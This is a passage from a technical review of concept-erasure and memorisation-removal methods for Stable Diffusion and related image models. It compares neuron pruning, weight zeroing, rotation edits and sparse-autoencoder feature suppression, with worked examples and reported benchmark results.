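$$uW-u\hat W=\frac{u\cdot x}{\|x\|^2+\lambda}\,(x'-x)\hat W.$$

The closed-form edit and the neuron edit are both rank-one changes. The first depends on the overlap with $x$, the text that the editor wants to redirect, and the second on the overlap with $w_j$, a column that the model learned from all its training captions. The editor can choose which neuron to switch off but cannot choose what else that neuron responds to.

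A small example shows the consequence. Let the embeddings for Van Gogh, "painting" and "bicycle" be at right angles to one another, and let the matrix have two neurons:

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron outputs 2 for Van Gogh and 0 for "painting", so comparing these two would select this neuron because it has the larger difference. It also outputs 3 for "bicycle", which the comparison doesn't include. The table shows the outputs after each edit, with $\lambda=0.01$.

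| Embedding | Old output | Closed-form edit | First neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$, Van Gogh | $(2,0)$ | $(0.02,0.99)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| $(0,1,0)$, painting | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(0,0,1)$, bicycle | $(3,1)$ | $(3,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |

Altering fewer neurons does not necessarily narrow the effect. The closed-form edit changes both neurons without changing the bicycle, while switching off one neuron changes the bicycle more than it changes Van Gogh. Switching off a neuron can also have the narrower effect. If Monet's embedding is at right angles to $w_j$, switching off the neuron does not change Monet, even when his embedding overlaps heavily with Van Gogh's. Which case is more common depends on how many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

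The effect also depends on whether the neuron belongs to a key or a value matrix. If a key neuron has the same output for every token in a prompt, switching it off raises or lowers all of an image position's attention scores by the same amount, and the softmax returns the same weights. A key neuron therefore has an effect only when its output differs between tokens. A value neuron with the same output for every token adds that output to every image position, because the attention weights sum to one, and switching the neuron off removes it everywhere. Basu and colleagues don't report separate results for keys and values.

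A neuron edit has the advantage of affecting every token, so it could also weaken a style that enters through the end marker or a painting's title, such as "Starry Night", which got past DiffQuickFix.

An editor could combine the two approaches by applying LocoEdit's formula to only the 100 top-ranked columns of a matrix and leaving the other 1,180 unchanged. This is possible because the formula solves for each column separately. For any prompt, those 100 outputs would change exactly as they do under LocoEdit. The edit would change fewer outputs than LocoEdit does, without deleting any columns, but it might also remove less of the style. Basu and colleagues didn't test this version.

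### Zeroing weights can also add a concept

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) had already used the term "concept neurons" for parts of Stable Diffusion v1.4, but there it meant single weights in the key and value matrices of attention layers. Setting these weights to zero makes a chosen subject appear, such as one particular cat from a user's photos, rather than removing a concept.

The method starts from a loss $L$ that is low when the model draws the cat in the photos and still draws other cats normally. If a weight $\theta$ shrinks slightly to $\alpha\theta$, the loss becomes approximately

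$$L(\alpha\theta)\approx L(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}.$$

Shrinking the weight therefore reduces the loss when $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive. Liu and colleagues add up this quantity at several points as the weights shrink, and set a weight to zero if its total exceeds a threshold. The search takes 1,000 gradient steps for one subject, so it is much closer to training than to ranking neurons by z-score.

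A single subject required zeroing an average of 1.32% of the attention weights. The images resembled the photos about as closely as those from Custom Diffusion, which fine-tunes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. CLIP similarity was 0.725 for Cones and 0.722 for Custom Diffusion. Zeroing the weights for a cat and a wooden pot together produced both in one picture. Four subjects required zeroing 7.01% of the weights.

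This success makes the name "concept neuron" misleading. The model is very unlikely to have stored a stranger's cat in weights whose removal makes the cat appear. A search over so many on-or-off choices can steer the model in many directions, and the weights it selects may have had nothing to do with the subject before.

The selected set isn't unique either. When Liu and colleagues searched for the cat and the pot jointly, the result shared only 53.27% of its weights with the combination of the two separate searches, in the one matrix they illustrate. They interpret this overlap as a sign that the two sets are similar, but it also means that quite different sets can serve the same purpose, so finding one doesn't identify where a model stores a concept. Similarly, if switching off one set of neurons weakens a style, switching off a different set might too.

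### ConceptPrune: cutting weights after the text has entered

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, remove concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.5 by zeroing single weights in its 16 feed-forward layers. They work in the second of each layer's two linear maps, which turns the hidden units back into image features. Their procedure adapts Wanda, a rule for compressing language models. Wanda deletes the least important weights, whereas ConceptPrune deletes those that matter most for the concept:

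1. The model generates images from pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", starting from the same noise.
2. At each denoising step, the method records the activity of every hidden unit. The score of the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\;\|h_j\|,$$

where $\|h_j\|$ is the square root of the summed squared activity of unit $j$ over all prompts and image positions.

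3. A weight counts as "skilled" if its score is among the top $k$% for its output on the Van Gogh prompts and is higher there than on the plain prompts.
4. The method zeroes every weight that was skilled in any of the first few denoising steps, and the zeros stay in place for the whole of generation. For styles, $k$ is 2 and the method uses about the first ten of 50 steps.

The factor $|W_{ij}|$ in step 3 is the same for both sets of prompts and cancels out, so the comparison only tests whether hidden unit $j$ is more active with the concept than without it. Any increase is enough, so a unit whose activity rises from 100 to 101 passes. If that unit's weights are large, it can lose them even though almost all of its activity serves other content. Conversely, a unit that is active only for Van Gogh can keep its weights if they are too small to reach the top 2%.

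Chavhan and colleagues report zeroing about 0.12% of the model's weights, or roughly a million. One of the wide key matrices contains about that many, and switching off 100 of its neurons removes 76,800 weights.

| | Basu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Chavhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "neuron" means | one output, with 768 weights | one weight | one weight |
| Location | key and value matrices in the controlling layers | key and value matrices in attention layers | second linear map of the feed-forward layers |
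| Basis for the choice | text embeddings | gradients from a subject's photos | activity during image generation |
| Effect of zeroing | a style fades | a chosen subject appears | a concept fades |

### How well did pruning work?

In the 2024 tests, ConceptPrune removed styles more strongly than several established methods. Chavhan and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of five artists. The first column below gives the average CLIP-Score for the removed artist, and the other columns give results on everyday captions.

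| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Removed artist | FID, everyday captions | CLIP-Score, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 42.1 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 34.1 | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 15.7 | 31.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 32.4 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 16.9 | 29.9 |

Of these methods, ConceptPrune also lowered the score on everyday captions the most, by 1.4 points, while UCE and Concept Ablation left it unchanged. Results varied by artist too, with scores after pruning of 23.6 for Monet, 29.2 for Van Gogh and 29.8 for Dalí.

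Chavhan and colleagues partly supply the control missing from Basu and colleagues' work. They also tried removing weights that met the opposite condition, those with higher scores on the plain prompts. In their example images, this damaged the object and kept Van Gogh's style. The choice of weights clearly mattered in those images, but Chavhan and colleagues give no success rate.

Pruning was also harder to get around with adversarial prompts. When success required Van Gogh to be the classifier's top prediction, UnlearnDiff restored his style in 2% of attempts after ConceptPrune, 32% after ESD and 94% after UCE. For nudity, it still succeeded in 64.8% of attempts after ConceptPrune, compared with 76.1% after ESD and 93.2% after UCE. This may be because UCE redirects particular text embeddings, while ConceptPrune removes weights from feed-forward layers, which process the image after the text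 has entered it. A new wording that leads to the same picture may still need those weights.

Chavhan and colleagues noticed that removing "English springer" also removed a few other dog breeds. In another test, they pruned weights for men or women to change the gender of people shown in 35 professions. This worked 87% of the time on average, but some failures removed the person from the picture.

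Evidence on how much ConceptPrune affects unrelated objects is inconsistent. In the 2024 paper, the classifier still recognised other objects 80.4% of the time after ConceptPrune and 80.2% after UCE. The later experiments on double projections found a large loss from ConceptPrune and a much smaller one from UCE. *ActErase* (2026) describes ConceptPrune's removal of objects as limited, although the removed object still appeared in only 0% to 14% of images in four tests. The model kept other objects in 65% to 73% of images.

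The settings may explain part of the disagreement. In the final version of the paper, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025) report trying values of $k$ from 0.5% to 5% for each concept and keeping the one with the best balance between removal and preservation. Using one fixed value would likely give a worse balance for some concepts.

### Pruning in SD3.5

Kumar and colleagues later ran ConceptPrune on SD3.5, where its unlearning accuracy for styles was 52.19%, compared with 37.9% for the unedited model.

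| SD3.5 after removing a style | Removed style not recognised | Other styles recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.9% | 62.1% | 94.3% |
| LocoEdit | 41.5% | 59.2% | 84.6% |
| UCE | 61.8% | 61.9% | 83.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 52.2% | 50.9% | 76.4% |

ConceptPrune reduced recognition of the target style by about 14 points, but it also reduced recognition of other styles by 11 points and of objects by 18. Much of the apparent removal could therefore be general damage. UCE removed more of the target style and hardly affected other styles. In a separate comparison of seven methods on SD3.5, ConceptPrune had the lowest retain accuracy on every measure.

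It did remove objects more selectively than styles. Unlearning accuracy for objects was 57.8%, about 52 points above the unedited model, while accuracy on other objects fell by 22 points. Chavhan and colleagues chose their settings for a U-Net, whereas SD3.5 uses a transformer, so a different sparsity or number of steps might give better results.

### Which part of the model is best to prune?

Basu and colleagues switched off neurons in key and value matrices, but these may not be the best place to prune. In the final version of *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan and colleagues also tried pruning the first feed-forward map and the query, key and value matrices of all cross-attention layers, but pruning the second feed-forward map worked better than any of these. This result may not apply to Basu and colleagues' method, because Chavhan and colleagues removed single weights across the whole U-Net instead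 of entire columns in the controlling layers.

*Forget-It-All* (2026), which removes several concepts at once, also found that targeting the second feed-forward map removed concepts most effectively and with the least loss of quality. Unlike ConceptPrune, it keeps some of the neurons that are active regardless of the concept. Keeping even a small share of them clearly improved the images without undoing the removal, and a moderate share worked best. One would expect this if ConceptPrune's rule cuts weights that are needed for almost every image.

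*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes NeurErase, a method that finds concept-related neurons in the value matrices of cross-attention layers and switches them off only during early denoising steps. All neurons stay on during the later steps, which add fine detail. The paper lists NeurErase as tested on, or adapted to, both early Stable Diffusion and SD-XL, which Basu and colleagues' neuron experiment did not include.

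## Can a single neuron hold an image, and does removing it last?

The strongest case for single-neuron edits comes from memorised images, which are training images that a model reproduces almost exactly when given their captions. In 2024, Hintersdorf and colleagues reported in *Finding NeMo* that switching off one neuron could stop Stable Diffusion v1.4 from copying certain images. Two years later, the same group showed that nearly all of these images could still be recovered.

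They tested their method, NeMo, on 500 captions known to trigger copying, taken from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. They measured copying with SSCD, a network built to detect copied images, which scores identical images at 1. A caption counted as verbatim if the highest-scoring of ten generated images scored above 0.7 against the training image. By the later study's count, 112 captions were verbatim. The other 388 were template captions, which reproduce only part of an image, such as the layout of a product photo, while details like the pattern on a phone case vary.

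### How NeMo selects neurons

Unlike an ordinary caption, a memorised caption leads to the same picture from every starting noise. The difference is visible after one denoising step. NeMo runs that step from ten different noises and compares the resulting changes using a standard measure of structural similarity. Copying counts as stopped if the highest similarity is below 0.428, which is the average for 50,000 ordinary captions plus one standard deviation.

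The search covers the value matrices of seven cross-attention layers, six on the way down the U-Net and one at the bottom:

1. For each neuron, NeMo averages the absolute output over all tokens of a prompt. The ordinary captions give this activity a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. For a memorised caption with activity $a$, NeMo computes $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$ and switches off every neuron with $|z|>5$.
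3. If the copying continues, NeMo lowers the threshold by 0.25 and also adds the most active neurons in each layer, one more per round, until the copying stops.
4. NeMo turns one layer's flagged neurons back on while the rest stay off. If the copying doesn't return, it drops that layer's neurons from the list.
5. It then does the same for each remaining neuron. The final set contains only neurons whose return restarts the copying.

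Without the last two steps, the median set has 26.5 neurons instead of 4 for verbatim captions, and 674.5 instead of 21 for template captions.

As with the weights in *Cones*, the final set of neurons isn't necessarily the only one that works. Suppose that switching off either neuron A or neuron B would stop the copying. With both off, if NeMo restores A first, the copying doesn't return, so NeMo removes A from the set and only B remains. If it restores B first, only A remains. Finding "one neuron" therefore shows that switching off that neuron is enough to stop the copying, not that the image depends on that neuron alone.

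Hintersdorf and colleagues chose value matrices after switching off whole matrices one at a time. Switching off value matrices in the upsampling blocks hardly affected copying. Switching off key matrices did affect it, but with some of them off, the pictures also stopped matching the prompt. Switching off half the neurons in a convolutional layer made the pictures worse without preventing the copies.

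### How many neurons did an image need?

| | Verbatim captions | Template captions |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of neurons | 4 | 21 |
| Five neurons or fewer | two-thirds | about 30% |
| 50 neurons or more | – | about a third |

For 28 verbatim captions, a quarter of the total, switching off a single neuron was enough to stop the model from reproducing the training image. Across all verbatim captions, switching off the identified neurons lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, and the outputs matched their captions about as well as before. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left the similarity at 0.80. This is much stronger evidence that the choice of neurons matters than Basu and colleagues' experiment with style neurons, which had no such comparison.

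Template copies were harder to stop. For a few captions, even switching off sets of more than 100 neurons didn't end the copying.

The edits did little harm to other images. Turning off up to 750 neurons at once, about 13% of the 5,760 in the seven matrices, barely changed FID on everyday captions. Turning off 750 random neurons also barely changed it, so the result may be due more to the model having value neurons to spare than to the selected neurons being specific to memorised images.

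NeMo also correctly found no neurons for 442 of 500 ordinary captions. For the other 58, it found a median of 62 neurons. Some of these captions may leave little room for variation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, give the example of a prompt for a black background, which makes many pixels nearly constant without any copying. A test based on similarity between pictures can wrongly classify this as memorisation.

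### What can one neuron contain?

A value neuron outputs one number per token, so it sends at most 77 numbers to the image for any prompt, while the latent of a single picture has 16,384 numbers. The neuron therefore can't contain the picture, but it can provide a signal that the rest of the network needs to produce it.

Some neurons were also shared between images. Two neurons in the first value matrix accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions, one mostly for pictures of people and the other for podcast covers, so whatever distinguishes one podcast cover from another must be somewhere else. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

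The signal may come mainly from the end of the prompt. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* reports that when the model copies an image, the caption's own words contribute little, while the end marker and its repeats contribute much more. Masking the marker and replacing the repeats with exclamation marks suppressed copying without changing any weights. Since NeMo averages activity over all tokens, its scores for a short caption mostly reflect these markers.

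Copied images aren't all produced the same way, though. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) finds that attention spikes on the end marker for verbatim copies, but reducing attention there was counterproductive for template copies. It concludes that no fixed rule for redistributing attention works for both.

### Do memorised images share a small set of weights?

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, looked for weights that many memorised images share. They scored the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the rule later used in ConceptPrune, comparing memorised captions with an empty prompt.

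The experiment used ten groups of ten captions drawn from a set of 500. For each group, less than 1% of the weights in these layers were selected, and the selections overlapped heavily across groups, especially in the early layers and the upsampling layers. Zeroing the weights selected for one group also reduced copying for the 490 captions outside it, with little effect on FID. The overlap was similar in Stable Diffusion v2.0.

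In another experiment, they fine-tuned v1.5 on a small photo collection in which 100 images appeared 50 times each, to make it memorise new images. A known extraction attack, which generates many pictures per caption and looks for near-duplicates, recovered eight of the 100 before pruning and none afterwards.

The overlap is weaker evidence for a special memorisation subspace than it seems. A weight that matters for almost any caption can score higher on a caption than on an empty prompt, so ten groups of ordinary captions might overlap heavily too. The study doesn't report that comparison. Success on the other 490 captions shows that the selected weights help block copies, but both this test and the extraction attack used captions as input.

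### Recovering the images with other inputs

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such edits remove the images from the model or only stop their captions from producing them. All five people who wrote the NeMo paper took part, so this was partly a test of their own method. The team edited the model with NeMo or with the weight pruning just described, then tried the original captions and altered text inputs. They counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten generated pictures scored above 0.7.

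| Verbatim images still reproduced | From the caption | With altered text inputs |
|---|---|---|
| v1.4 after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| v1.4 after weight pruning | 0% | 72% |
| v2.0 after NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| v2.0 after weight pruning | 0% | 53% |

The unedited v1.4 reproduced 98% of the images from their captions. NeMo therefore blocked most captions but removed almost none of the images. Weight pruning did better, though most images remained in v1.4. The v2.0 results are based on only 32 images, because its developers had removed more duplicates from the training data.

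Recovering an image with altered inputs doesn't by itself prove that the model stored it, because with enough effort, altered inputs can also make the model produce an image it never memorised. At the level of effort used in the table, they reproduced at most 2% of images the model hadn't memorised, but with three times the effort they reproduced 25%. "Still stored" here means that an image is much easier to recover than one the model hadn't memorised.

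More aggressive editing didn't solve the problem. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied NeMo five times, each time against the inputs that still worked after the previous round, and new inputs still reproduced 99% of the images. Zeroing 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1% lowered the rate to 1%, but FID on everyday captions worsened from 16.9 to 37.3. Pictures generated from reworded versions of the captions also got worse, so the pruning had also removed weights the model needed for the ordinary content of those images.

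An edit that stops a caption from producing a memorised image can still be worthwhile on a server that accepts only typed prompts, because it blocks the most obvious way to obtain a copy. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for wordings that would get around either edit using UnlearnDiff, the automated attack from the earlier tests of concept removal, and recovered no memorised images. But anyone with the weights can bypass the text encoder and supply other inputs directly, so an owner who has to delete a private photo before publishing a model needs to remove what the model has stored.

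### Is the image in one place?

If a memorised image were stored locally, the inputs that trigger it should have something in common. Kowalczuk and colleagues looked for similarities in the text embeddings, the model's activity and the weights that the two methods select. For one memorised image, they collected 100 altered inputs that all reproduced it.

On average, the inputs were further apart in the embedding space than the embeddings of 100 unrelated prompts, and almost any region the researchers searched contained one. Blocking the neighbourhood of the caption would leave the inputs elsewhere untouched.

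The activity these 100 inputs caused also varied. In the layers that NeMo and weight pruning use, the activity patterns were on average about as far apart as those for 100 captions of different memorised images. In NeMo's layers this is largely because the inputs themselves were scattered, since a value matrix usually sends distant embeddings to distant outputs. The feed-forward layers give more independent evidence, and there the inputs for the same image produced slightly more similar activity than the captions did. The difference was clearer in layers that work directly on image features and grew with depth in the network, so the activity may start far apart and then partly converge.

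The two methods selected different weights depending on the input. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured agreement as the number of weights selected for both inputs divided by the number selected for either. For weight pruning, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 0.8 in most layers, but a layer with no selected neurons counted as perfect agreement. In the first layer, where NeMo finds most of its neurons, agreement was only about 0.6, similar to that for captions of different images.

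These tests are strong evidence against a single local trigger. They are less conclusive about where the image is stored, since many different triggers could lead to the same storage location. They also cover only one image, and neither method searches the self-attention or convolutional layers.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

Kowalczuk and colleagues then trained all the model's weights to stop it from copying. For each memorised image, they used NeMo to block the original and generated similar pictures that weren't copies. They trained the model to produce these pictures in response to altered inputs that had triggered the copy, and included ordinary images and captions to preserve its other abilities.

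| v1.4 after fine-tuning | Reproduced with altered text inputs |
|---|---|
| ESD | 98% |
| Concept Ablation | 97% |
| SISS, a method for unlearning single images | 39% |
| Whole-model training with altered inputs | 2% |

After five passes, altered inputs reproduced only 2% of the images, and 6% on v2.0. The result also held after further training on ordinary images, with a rate of 3%. Five passes for 112 images would take about two and a half hours on one A100 graphics card.

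The 2% rate depends on how hard the test searches for inputs. When Kowalczuk and colleagues doubled the search effort, the rate rose to 29%, compared with 8% for images the model had never memorised. Training against inputs from this harder search lowered the rate to 5%. The method removed images much better than NeMo did, but its standard version left some easier to recover than images the model had never memorised.

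FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6, but two models that predict human preference ranked the images below the original model's. A short round of further training on ordinary images closed most of that gap.

Kowalczuk and colleagues trained low-rank LoRA add-ons like those in MACE, with rank 128, on all fully connected layers and then on the convolutional layers as well, but altered inputs still reproduced memorised images after 50 passes. They take this as further evidence that memorisation is spread across the model. But the add-ons were also spread across many layers, so the failure may have more to do with their low rank. Training a few layers without the low-rank restriction would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

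### Does this apply to styles and objects?

Kowalczuk and colleagues treat a memorised image and a concept as different targets. Removing a memorised photo of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, but removing the concept "car" should not. ESD and Concept Ablation were designed to remove concepts, so their failure on memorised images doesn't show that they fail on concepts.

Kim and Lee describe a similar difference in geometric terms. For example, two sets of 64-by-64-pixel images could each vary in only 64 ways. In what they call concept memorisation, the variation affects the whole picture, such as its shapes, pose or lighting. In verbatim memorisation, it might be confined to one 8-by-8-pixel patch, while the other 4,032 pixels stay fixed. A copied image therefore has an original to compare against, but a style has no single correct picture, so its removal is harder to confirm.

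Even so, concept edits can block a name without removing what the name refers to. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) removed ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. They then gave each edited model altered text inputs and had it finish pictures that the original model had started. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed concept, and the last column shows how often it recognised unrelated ones.

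| | Prompted by name | Altered text inputs | Picture started by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The original model generated the partly finished pictures by running the first ten of 50 denoising steps. When it also ran the remaining 40, it reached 78.0%. Gradient ascent trains a model directly to make the target concept less likely.

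After UCE, the model rarely drew the concepts when prompted by name, but altered inputs brought them back in most pictures. These inputs might sometimes assemble an object from parts the model still knows, and a partly generated picture already contains traces of the target. Neither test alone proves that the model still stores a concept, but in both tests, the same methods left the most behind.

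The two methods that resisted best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. That fits a difference between images and concepts. The model doesn't need one exact photo for anything else, so training can remove it with little effect on other images. Van Gogh's style consists of colours, brushstrokes and shapes that also occur in other pictures, so removing all of them would affect many more images.

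Neuron edits for styles still need this kind of test. ConceptPrune's strong resistance to UnlearnDiff doesn't establish that the style is gone, because UnlearnDiff also failed to recover memorised images after pruning with the same kind of scoring rule, while other inputs recovered most of them. Basu and colleagues tested their style neurons only with ordinary prompts, and Hintersdorf and colleagues left a version of NeMo for concepts to future work.

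## Are learned features better units than neurons?

If every neuron stood for one concept, a layer could represent only as many concepts as it has neurons. It can represent many more if each concept is a direction, meaning a pattern of outputs across several neurons, and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It makes most neurons polysemantic, meaning that each one is part of the patterns for many concepts.

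Two neurons are enough to represent three concepts in this way:

| Concept | Normal output | First neuron off | Second neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | $(1,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Bicycle | $(-0.5,0.87)$ | $(0,0.87)$ | $(-0.5,0)$ |
| Dog | $(-0.5,-0.87)$ | $(0,-0.87)$ | $(-0.5,0)$ |

A later layer can detect a concept by taking the dot product of the output and that concept's direction, then setting negative results to zero. The result is 1 for the matching concept and −0.5, which becomes zero, for the other two. Switching off the first neuron removes Van Gogh but also weakens the results for bicycle and dog by a quarter. Switching off the second leaves Van Gogh intact but makes bicycle and dog indistinguishable.

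Superposition works best when few concepts appear at once. For a bicycle in Van Gogh's style, the outputs add up to $(0.5,0.87)$, and both signals fall to 0.5. Layers with hundreds of neurons have room for many directions that barely overlap.

Xiahou and colleagues argue that polysemantic neurons make neuron-level edits imprecise. The work they cite for this concerns other networks, such as language models, so it is less certain how far the point applies to Stable Diffusion's neurons.

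### Three ways to change a cat

In their experiment with a cat, Sun and colleagues halved the key and value weights, rotated whole layers, and also rotated each neuron separately. By "neuron" they mean the set of weights that connects one coordinate of the text embedding to all the outputs, so each neuron corresponds to an input coordinate, unlike the neurons that Basu and colleagues switched off.

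| Change to the matrices | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Halve all weights | Hardly any |
| Rotate the whole layer together | The cat clearly changes |
| Rotate each neuron separately | Image quality drops sharply |

Rotating the whole layer turns every output equally, so the angles between the outputs for different tokens don't change. The rest of the U-Net still responds to the old directions, which would explain why the cat changes while the picture stays coherent. Separate rotations also change those angles. The results suggest that a concept depends on a direction across the whole layer. However, the evidence is only a set of example images. The comparison is also fair only if the separate rotations were as small as the shared one, and the test doesn't show what a single output neuron contributes.

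Orthogonal Concept Erasure, the method that Sun and colleagues built on this result, edits a layer by rotating it. With old phrases $X$, replacements $X'$, protected embeddings $P$ and old weights $\hat W$, its basic form looks for the rotation $R$ that minimises

$$\|X\hat W R-X'\hat W\|^2+\|P\hat W R-P\hat W\|^2,\qquad R^\top R=I.$$

This is UCE's objective with the new weights restricted to $\hat W R$, and it still has a closed-form solution. If the matrix $A$ stacks $X\hat W$ and $P\hat W$, and the matrix $B$ stacks $X'\hat W$ and $P\hat W$, then the singular value decomposition $A^\top B=U\Sigma V^\top$ gives the best rotation, $R=UV^\top$.

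To remove many concepts at once, the method compares the space spanned by the old phrases with the space spanned by their replacements, instead of matching the phrases pair by pair. After it removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in 4.3 seconds, a face-recognition program still recognised 3.4% of them and 94.4% of the celebrities who weren't removed. SPEED reached 5.2% and 92.7% in the same test. A rotation can redirect an output but can't shorten it, and Sun and colleagues note that the resulting image may fall between the old concept and its replacement.

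### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts from a layer's mixed activity. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained two of them on Stable Diffusion v1.5. At each image position, the autoencoder receives the layer's 1,280 outputs as a vector $x$ and computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b.$$

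The vector $z$ has 20,480 entries, called features. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so $\hat x$ is a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of 32 directions.

In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could learn one feature each for Van Gogh, the bicycle and the dog. An editor could then subtract Van Gogh's direction only when the Van Gogh feature is active, without affecting the bicycle or the dog. A matrix that removed the same direction from every output would weaken those two by a quarter, as would switching off the first neuron. The feature edit is more precise because a nonlinear step determines when to subtract the direction.

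Training doesn't guarantee that a feature will match a concept a person would name. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and in Cywiński and Deja's two autoencoders it missed 18% and 20% of the variation in the layer's activity.

### SAeUron: suppressing features during generation

SAeUron edits the activity between two blocks of the U-Net and leaves the weights unchanged. To choose the features for a concept $c$, it compares each feature's share of the average activity with and without the concept:

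$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(\neg c)}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activity of feature $i$ at a given denoising step. The method selects one feature per step for a style and an average of 1.9 for an object. Whenever a selected feature is more active than usual, SAeUron multiplies it by a negative number, which pushes the activity away from the concept.

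On the *UnlearnCanvas* test bed, this worked very well for styles and less well for objects. The table compares it with SalUn, a fine-tuning method that first selects the weights most relevant to the concept.

| | Unlearning accuracy | Other concepts of the same kind | Concepts of the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| SalUn, styles | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
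| SAeUron, objects | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SalUn, objects | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

For objects, training selected weights therefore did better than editing features on all three measures. SAeUron had an advantage in this test because its autoencoders were trained on prompts that named the benchmark's styles and objects.

Training took about 28 hours for the object autoencoder and 59 for the style one, on a single graphics card. Cywiński and Deja report that generation takes 10% longer, but Xiahou and colleagues measured a 73% increase on SDXL-Turbo with four steps. Anyone who runs the model locally can detach the autoencoder and recover the original model.

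### Features detect objects better than they remove them

Classifier scores are a poor guide to whether the edited pictures look right. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to detect grey blobs, blank images and ghostly shapes after object removal. It detected these artifacts in 57% of SAeUron's images, compared with 2% of the unedited model's. For three other feature-based methods, the rate was 43% to 61%.

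One of the three was *SAEmnesia* (2025), from an overlapping team. Another weakness of SAeUron is that its training can spread one concept over several features, which SAEmnesia addresses by using labelled concepts during training. Artifacts still appeared in about half of its images. On a sample of 150 images, 18 human raters found artifacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the vision-language model had found them in 40%.

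The likely cause is how much steering changes the activity vectors. SAeUron's multipliers for objects go as far as −30, and Cassano and colleagues found that the vectors' length, normally about 100, sometimes reached 1,000 after steering. The rest of the U-Net rarely receives such large values. SAeUron uses a multiplier of only −1 for styles, so these artifact rates may not apply to them.

Cassano and colleagues then used the features only to locate the object, and replaced the activity at those positions with activity from elsewhere in the same image. The artifact rate fell from 57% to 16%, unlearning accuracy fell only from 87% to 85%, and style recognition rose from 74% to 87%. The replacement had to include the positions next to the detected ones, because without them unlearning accuracy was 49%. The method also hardly helped with dogs, for which the artifact rate fell only from 57% to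 53%.

### Xiahou and colleagues: features as training targets

Xiahou and colleagues train a single cross-attention block on targets they compute by suppressing the concept's features in an autoencoder. They use the autoencoder only for this step, and the finished model runs without it.

Their selection rule keeps every feature that scores at least a fifth as high as the best one. The most relevant feature gets the full negative multiplier, and the others get proportionally less.

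| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Unlearning accuracy, unedited | 11.6% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Unlearning accuracy, edited | 97.6% | 62.5% | 70.4% | 46.0% |

Suppressing a single feature could remove nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for "church" did not remove churches. Xiahou and colleagues suggest that a church consists of several visual parts, such as spires and walls, each with its own features. A feature can therefore be narrower than the concept an editor wants to remove. The edit can also be too broad, since removing nudity sometimes removed the whole person.

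The short training time does not include training the autoencoders, which Xiahou and colleagues took ready-made. An editor also has to tune the suppression strength for each concept and model. The best multipliers were between −5 and −9 on SDXL-Turbo and between −15 and −120 on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

### Kumar and colleagues: a sparse layer inside the model

Kumar and colleagues' method, BLOCK, builds the features into the model permanently. It replaces the layer that passes text embeddings to the image model with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input. In SD3.5 and FLUX, BLOCK also replaces the layer that processes the pooled text vector.

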